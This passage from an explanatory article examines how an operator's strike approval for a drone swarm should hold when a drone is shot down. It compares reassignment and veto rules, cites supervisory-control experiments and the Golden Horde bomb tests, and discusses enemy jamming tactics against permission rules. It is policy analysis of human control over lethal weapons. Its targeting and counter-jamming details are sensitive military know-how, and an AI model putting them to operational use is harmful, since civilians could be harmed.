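The advantage can also rise. If the aircraft have already taken off and can't turn back, destroying the radar even a minute late may save their crews. A commander might then accept more than 0.5 expected casualties. But the operator's approval doesn't cover a higher number, because the operator set the cap for a different situation. Someone with the authority to raise the cap has to do so.

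### Harmless changes, advance limits and fresh observation

A reassignment doesn't undermine the approval if it changes nothing that anyone weighed, as when an identical drone arrives from the same side a few seconds later. The same is true if the replacement drone has a smaller danger radius, provided the approval doesn't lead to more attempts. Other differences require either a limit set before launch or another look at the target.

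| What differs | Limit that planners can set before launch | When it needs fresh observation |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead and fuze | An estimate for the most dangerous drone in the group | Not for the weapon itself |
| Direction and dive angle | A permitted sector and a minimum dive angle | If people could have moved to where misses would fall |
| Delay against a building or other fixed target | A latest time of impact | If its use may have changed or civilians can reach the area |
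| Delay against a vehicle | A short time limit and a search area | Whenever the drones have lost sight of it |
| Damage or surrender since the approval | None that can replace looking | If another weapon may have hit the target, or there are signs of surrender |
| Number of people nearby | A maximum head count | Whenever civilians can come and go |
| Military advantage | A time after which the strike no longer helps | When plans change, though this takes news from the commander, not a camera |

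The dividing line depends on the target's location as well as the kind of difference. A six-minute delay is trivial for a bunker on an uninhabited island but serious for a radar beside a farmyard. Planners can move a fact from the last column to the middle one by assuming the worst. If at most eight people could ever fit in the yard, the cap of 0.5 would hold at any hour and nobody would need to count them. However, planners who assume the worst everywhere will rule out many strikes that would have harmed no civilians.

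Drone 2 could itself count the people in the yard and strike only if there are eight or fewer, without a new human decision, as long as its camera can see them and its software can tell people from fence posts. But if the link were jammed and a barn hid the yard, nobody would learn of a reason to cancel the attack. The latest count would still be the six people in the picture from 14:20, and software using that count would calculate 0.4 however many people were now in the yard.

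## Ways to write approvals that survive a loss or lapse with it

A commander who expects to lose drones can decide in advance how a loss affects an approval, using one of five main rules. The software can require the operator to approve every reassignment, or the operator can approve fallback pairings before launch. The approval can cover any drone that stays within stated limits. The software can proceed with a reassignment unless the operator objects in time. The strike can also lapse or wait if its drone is lost.

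The three-drone example is a useful test because the software's new plan contains one acceptable strike and one unacceptable one. After the gun crew shoots down drone 1, the highest-scoring plan sends drone 2 to the radar and drone 3 to the launcher. Drone 2's strike at 14:41 is expected to cause 0.4 civilian casualties, within the operator's cap of 0.5. Drone 3's larger warhead raises the daytime casualty estimate for the workshop near the launcher from 2 to 12, above the limit of five there. The operator would want drone 2 to take the radar and drone 3 to stay on the truck. That plan scores 10.2, compared with 11.2 for the software's plan and 8.0 if both drones keep their old targets.

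| Rule | Who decides, and when | Drone 2 and the radar | Drone 3 and the launcher | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The operator, after the loss | Strikes if the operator agrees in time | Stays on the truck if the operator notices the estimate of 12 | Time, attention and a working link |
| Fallback pairings | The operator, before launch | Strikes | Stays on the truck, because the operator rejected this pairing | Hours of planning for a large group |
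| Stated limits | The operator sets the limits before launch, and the software applies them after the loss | Strikes | Stays on the truck, if the software has the estimate | Nobody considers facts that the limits leave out |
| Proceed unless stopped | The software, unless the operator objects after the loss | Strikes | Strikes, unless the operator objects | A missed prompt lets a bad strike through |
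| Abort or hold | The commander, before launch | Leaves the radar alone, or circles until the operator answers | Stays on the truck | The radar survives, at least for a while |

### Asking the operator again

If the software needs the operator's approval to reassign targets, drones 2 and 3 stay on their approved targets until the operator answers. Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale of automation in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. This arrangement is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts.

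If the prompt shows "0.4" beside one new pairing and "12" beside the other, the operator can accept the first and refuse the second within seconds. With only "New plan: accept?" on the screen, the operator has to take both strikes or neither, and may not learn about the workshop at all.

Even a good prompt takes time to answer. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured the delays when 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. After selecting a drone with a problem, participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to send it a solution. A drone that had to queue behind another waited 35 seconds. When a participant failed to notice that a drone needed help, the average delay was 263.7 seconds.

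A drone 3 kilometres from the radar, flying at 30 metres a second, reaches it in 100 seconds, so an operator who took 81.5 seconds to answer would leave it less than 20 seconds to turn and attack. The figures are a poor guide to how long a real operator would need, because a yes or no should be quicker than the replanning in this experiment and the simulation ran at about four times real speed. They are better evidence that the worst delays come from problems nobody has noticed, which is a reason to make the prompt hard to miss.

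Cummings and Mitchell also put the delays into a formula for the largest number of drones one person can supervise:

number of drones = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

NT is how long a drone can go without attention, IT is how long it takes to deal with it, and WT is how long it waits first. If each drone can go ten minutes without attention and then takes 81.5 seconds, the limit is 8.4 drones. Adding a 35-second wait lowers it to 6.2. In the experiment, counting the waits cut the predicted number of drones by 36 to 67 per cent. But the formula assumes that drones need help independently of each other. After a loss, several surviving drones may get new targets at once, so the queue is longest when the answers are most urgent.

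This rule fails completely under jamming because the operator can't be asked, so the radar survives. Some weapons can't contact the operator even without jamming. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* describes a loitering munition that has no radio link after take-off and searches for an enemy radar for up to two hours.

### Experiments on redirecting missiles in flight

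When the US Navy was designing controls for the redirectable Tomahawk, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile for each new target. They gave 64 engineering students printed tables of missiles and targets. A number in a cell meant the missile could reach the target and showed how much time the student had left to decide. Each student worked once with the computer's ranking of the best three missiles and once without it. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the briefing included intelligence the computer could not take into account.

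Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. But they chose the wrong missile significantly more often when the ranking was wrong. The next prototype therefore listed every missile that could do the job without recommending one.

When a swarm recommends a new plan, an operator may approve drone 3's strike on the launcher mainly because the software proposed it. The swarm could instead show all the possible pairings of drones and targets, with their harm estimates and the time left to choose, but the operator would need longer to read them than a single proposal.

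In a later simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles while answering questions in a chat window. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) say an operator could control 12 missiles, provided the missiles fly and navigate by themselves, but only five armed drones attacking air defences, where the operator has more to do.

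Many of the Navy participants answered every chat message before turning to an urgent redirection, although their instructors had repeatedly told them that chat was the least important task. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, counted participants as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after an urgent notice. Chatty participants had lower overall scores, with a modest correlation of −0.29. This analysis was unplanned, so it is only suggestive, but holding back routine messages on screen while a pairing awaits approval would be a simple precaution.

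The more recent *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) looked at the loss itself. In the study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm was two drones smaller than in the previous clip, they tended to report a higher workload than when its size had not changed, though they were about as accurate. The effect disappeared when the drop was much larger. An operator who has just lost a drone or two may therefore not feel that the work has become easier. But the participants were members of the public watching dots, and Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

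Keeping a person in the decision can also help that person stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they kept control of weapon release than under full automation. But the benefit can wear off. In another experiment, reviewed by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators who had to approve usually correct plans gradually came to accept them automatically, and more strikes hit things that were not targets. Asking for approval again therefore protects the people in the workshop only if the operator still reads the prompt.

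### Fallback pairings and 1,350 cases

The operator can avoid most of this by considering possible losses before launch. Staff would then have time to find the estimate of 12 for drone 3 against the launcher. The operator would reject that pairing, approve drone 2 as a fallback for the radar, and leave drone 3 assigned to the truck. This works under jamming because the drones already have the operator's decisions on board.

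With three drones, there are six ways to lose one or two. The highest-scoring plans for these six cases contain only two pairings that the operator has not already approved: drone 2 with the radar and drone 3 with the launcher. If the operator rejects either pairing, a planner would also have to work out a few second-best plans, but could finish all of this in minutes.

The number of cases grows quickly with the size of the group. Twenty drones can lose one member in 20 ways, two in 190 ways and three in 1,140 ways, which makes 1,350 cases. Checking them at one minute each takes 22.5 hours. If the new plan also depends on the order in which the drones go down, there are 7,240 cases. Planning for three losses may not be enough. If each drone has a 10 per cent chance of being shot down, about 13 per cent of missions lose more than three drones, and if the chance is 30 per cent, about 89 per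 cent do.

An operator can approve pairings of drones and targets instead of complete plans. Twenty drones and twenty targets make 400 pairings, and the list doesn't grow when drones are shot down. If the drones come in only two models, staff need to check just 40 combinations of model and target. The software may then use any plan made up of approved pairings. But the operator no longer knows which strikes will happen together. Ten strikes that are acceptable individually could be unacceptable together, so the approval may also need a cap on the whole raid.

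Fallback approvals also go out of date. Drone 2 would still be paired with the radar on the list at 14:55, when the farmyard fills up for the meal, so the approval needs to specify the circumstances in which it holds as well as the drone.

### Approval within stated limits

The operator could write: "Until 15:00, any of the three drones may strike the radar if expected civilian casualties are 0.5 or lower, and the launcher if they are five or lower." This resembles the type 3 clearance that controllers give to human crews. The casualty cap would stop drone 2 from striking the radar during the meal.

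The software has to apply the limits while it is choosing the new pairings. It then rules out pairing drone 3 with the launcher and finds the plan worth 10.2. If it checks the limits only at the end of the flight, drone 3 turns towards the launcher, is barred from attacking it, and by then might be too far away to reach the truck.

Limits work only for facts that planners foresee and that the drones can measure or receive. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* notes that operators of some loitering munitions and swarms may be unable to intervene after launch, so the launch decision rests on the class of target, the geography and a time window. Drone 2 could not determine from any of these how many people are in the farmyard.

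*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, the commander's intent and mission plans into clauses that machines execute and a legal officer reviews. People would then have to settle ambiguities before the flight, such as whether "one strike" means one attempt or one hit. But the paper leaves the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. In its fictional example of a search-and-rescue mission, the drone receives a decision to withdraw the mission's authority only when the link returns.

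A commander can limit that delay by making the approval expire after a few minutes unless the operator renews it, but a jammer could then stop the raid by blocking the renewals.

### Golden Horde

The US Air Force tested weapons that choose among targets within limits fixed before launch. Its Golden Horde programme fitted Small Diameter Bombs with radios, a processor and a seeker that detects GPS jammers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) explains that a mission planner loads constraints, called rules of engagement, into the bombs. The bombs also carry an approved list of "plays", group behaviours they can switch on or off when certain conditions hold.

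On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of these bombs. They communicated with each other and detected a jammer, but determined from the preloaded rules that it was not the most important target, and identified the two highest-priority targets. However, an improper software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation systems, so the bombs hit a failsafe location instead.

In this failure, the bombs still came down at a place that people had chosen, which is better than an arbitrary one. But a glide bomb has no engine to keep it circling, so aborting its strike means hitting something else. Planners writing an abort rule therefore have to check the failsafe location for civilians too, and set a time when that check expires.

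On 19 February 2021, with the software fault fixed, four bombs identified a pop-up target, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times (Air Force Research Laboratory, *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*, 2021). The final flight, on 25 May, used six bombs from two F-16s. A ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight. Two bombs attacked a single location together, and two others coordinated an attack on separate targets (Air Force Research Laboratory, *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations*, 2021).

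The laboratory does not report that any bomb took over the target of one that had been shot down. But dividing targets among four bombs in flight requires much the same calculation, so a play such as "if a bomb stops transmitting, the next one takes its target" seems feasible. If the mission planner put that play on the list before take-off, it would be a fallback approved in advance. The rules of engagement would then limit when the bombs could use it.

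The laboratory calls the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preloaded rules and approved plays. Under the Pentagon's definition, whether they are semi-autonomous depends on whether somebody had selected the pop-up target before the flight. *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, reports the laboratory's assurance that the targets, plays and rules were all predetermined and that no AI or machine learning was used to select or change targets.

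Project Ploughshares was more worried about the programme's next stage, a simulation environment called the Colosseum in which more companies could test their own versions. The group wondered whether those systems might adapt plays in ways the operators had not anticipated. It also thought it unclear how much control people would keep if weapons could change targets based on data from their own sensors. If software can rewrite a play, approving a list of plays no longer determines what the weapons will do. The operator would need limits on the results, such as which targets the weapons may hit and how much harm they may cause.

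### Silence as consent

If the software may proceed unless the operator objects, drone 2 turns towards the radar at once and drone 3 turns towards the launcher. The operator has perhaps 30 seconds to notice the estimate of 12 and stop drone 3. When everything works, this protects the workshop as well as asking the operator again would, without delaying drone 2.

In the experiment with four simulated drones, participants with the most automated version had up to 30 seconds to veto each arming and firing. Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list, and the participant had to make sure that no drone attacked it. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that, across all four levels of automation, drones destroyed seven such targets in sessions with many changes of plan and one in sessions with few. Participants with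 a veto and those who did everything by hand both made more of these errors than those with intermediate levels of automation. With three people at each level, the differences were not statistically significant.

Cummings and Mitchell advise caution about veto systems for releasing weapons, because a mistake could do so much harm. In earlier research on supervising up to four drones, one study found that approval worked better than a veto, but a follow-up found no difference. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system gave operators about 15 seconds to veto its decisions, and it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also blame confusing, often incorrect displays and poor training.

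When the link is jammed, the drone can't distinguish an operator who agrees from one who never saw the question. Suppose the operator would object to one reassignment in five, and a question and its answer have a 30 per cent chance of getting through. Out of 100 reassignments, the drone receives no objection in 94: 70 because the link failed and 24 because the operator had no objection. The operator would have objected to 14 of those 94, so silence lowers the chance of an objection only from 20 per cent to about 15.

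A designer can make an operator's silence more informative by requiring the console to acknowledge each question. The drone would proceed without an answer only if the console had confirmed that the question was on the screen and the link had stayed up until the time ran out. Otherwise it would have to follow another rule. The acknowledgement still would not prove that anyone had read the question.

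### Abort or hold

Under the most cautious rule, an approval lapses when its drone is lost. Drones 2 and 3 keep their old targets, and the raid scores 2.2 less than under the best acceptable plan, but no drone makes a strike the operator did not consider.

Holding keeps more options open. Drone 2 could circle out of range of the guns until the operator answers, much as a Tomahawk did in the 2015 test reported by Shephard Media. But a circling drone uses up its battery and may still be in danger. If it has a 5 per cent chance of being shot down each minute, waiting five minutes reduces the expected value of its attack on the radar from 7.0 to 5.4. After about seven and a half minutes, the operator would have done better to send it straight to the launcher, which was worth 4.8.

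Commanders can combine several rules in one approval. For the radar, it could read: "Drone 2 may replace drone 1 until 15:00 if it counts eight or fewer people in the yard. If it can't meet these conditions, it must ask. If it has no answer within two minutes, it must return to its original target." This approval uses a fallback pairing first, refers only doubtful cases to the operator and treats silence as a refusal. It fits the Pentagon directive's requirement that a weapon stop or get further input when it can't stay within its limits.

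### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

That approval doesn't cover evidence that comes and goes. Drone 2's camera might show twelve people in the yard, then smoke, then a single frame with seven. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli proposes that in such cases a weapon should lose a permission immediately when the evidence for it fails, and regain it only on evidence that lasts.

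By permission Oktenli means what the software may do without fresh human input. Legal authority stays with commanders and operators. The proposal has four parts:

1. Before the weapon enters service, its developers define the evidence required for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking.
2. A failure of essential evidence removes the permission at once. Getting it back takes evidence that persists, independent confirmation, fresh operator input or some combination of these.
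3. A regained permission stays tied to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, camera image or software version changes before the attack, the old permission no longer counts.
4. Testers deliberately attack the process by which the weapon regains permission.

Oktenli writes about sensors, satellite navigation and links that degrade under electronic attack. Extending the proposal to drones that have been shot down is natural if the lost drone was supplying evidence. If drone 1 was the only one watching the farmyard, its loss would suspend permission to strike the radar until another drone could see the yard. If drone 1 carried only a warhead, no evidence has been lost, and the swarm has to check only what changes when drone 2 is used instead.

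The third part usefully keeps permission from passing to a new drone along with the target. Suppose drone 2 gets permission by making its own count of the yard, and the gun crew then shoots it down as well. Drone 3 would need its own view of the yard, or drone 2's count if that was still recent enough.

Permission should return only when the evidence lasts for several checks. Suppose twenty people are in the yard, and the software checks once a second for a minute but wrongly counts eight or fewer in one check out of five. If one acceptable count restores permission, drone 2 will almost certainly regain it within that minute. Requiring five acceptable counts in a row lowers the chance to about 1.4 per cent, and requiring ten makes it negligible. At 30 metres a second, the drone flies 300 metres during ten checks.

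This works only against errors that come and go. If the barn hides the yard, waiting won't help, and drone 2 needs a view from another direction.

### The enemy's incentive to jam or shoot

An enemy who knows that weapons lose permissions when evidence fails could stay safe by jamming constantly. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and links. Leaving permissions unchanged would not defeat those attacks, and it would let weapons shoot when the evidence is uncertain. It is better to plan a useful reduced mode before the mission, in which a weapon that may not attack can still navigate, track the target, relay data or return. The weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed, and some types of target may stay open to attack if several independent onboard sensors agree.

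The same reply applies to an enemy who shoots down a few drones. Losing drone 1 lowers the raid's score from 17.0 to 10.2, even if drone 2 is allowed to take over the radar strike. If the loss also suspends that strike, the score falls to 8.0, so the enemy gains another 2.2. If any loss made the whole swarm abort, one successful shot would save all three targets. A commander who keeps each suspension as narrow as the evidence allows gives the enemy much less reason to exploit the rule.

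However, an enemy can also exploit Oktenli's slow recovery. The Modern War Institute article warns that brief bursts of interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, and that an enemy could use them to influence when a weapon regains permission. Slow recovery prevents that but prolongs the effect of each burst. If a drone needs ten seconds of unbroken contact to recover, a one-second burst every ten seconds keeps the permission suspended while the jammer transmits only a tenth of the time. The designer can reduce this weakness by accepting evidence that radio jamming doesn't affect, such as a camera's view of the yard. Oktenli also wants the recovery rule to vary with the mission, since a short-range defence against a mass attack can't wait as long as a loitering munition near civilians.

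The objection is strongest when the radar is about to guide missiles against friendly aircraft, because suspending the strike could then also lead to deaths. That is a reason for the commander to decide before launch how much uncertainty to accept at that radar, rather than for the software to treat the strike as safe when it has no sensor data.

### What a test would measure

The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems already calls for testing under electronic attack, deceptive inputs and degraded conditions. According to Oktenli, it does not yet include a standard measurement of how the weapon's permissions change over time. Testers would plot the permissions during an attack and check whether each one ends at the declared point, returns too early or flips back and forth under pulsed jamming. They would also check whether old evidence survives a software change.

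To extend the test to lost drones, testers could switch off drone 1 at different points in the flight, and in other runs block its messages while it flies on. They could then measure:

- how long the swarm takes to suspend a strike that depended on drone 1's evidence
- how often it lets through a bad pairing, such as drone 3 with the launcher
- how often it blocks an acceptable one, such as drone 2 with the radar
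- how old the evidence is when a drone strikes
- how many requests reach the operator, and how many the operator answers correctly in time.

Testers have to report bad pairings and blocked good ones together, because a swarm that never attacks would make no bad pairings. They also need many runs, because even if they see no bad strike in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 runs without a bad strike, most of which would have to be simulated.
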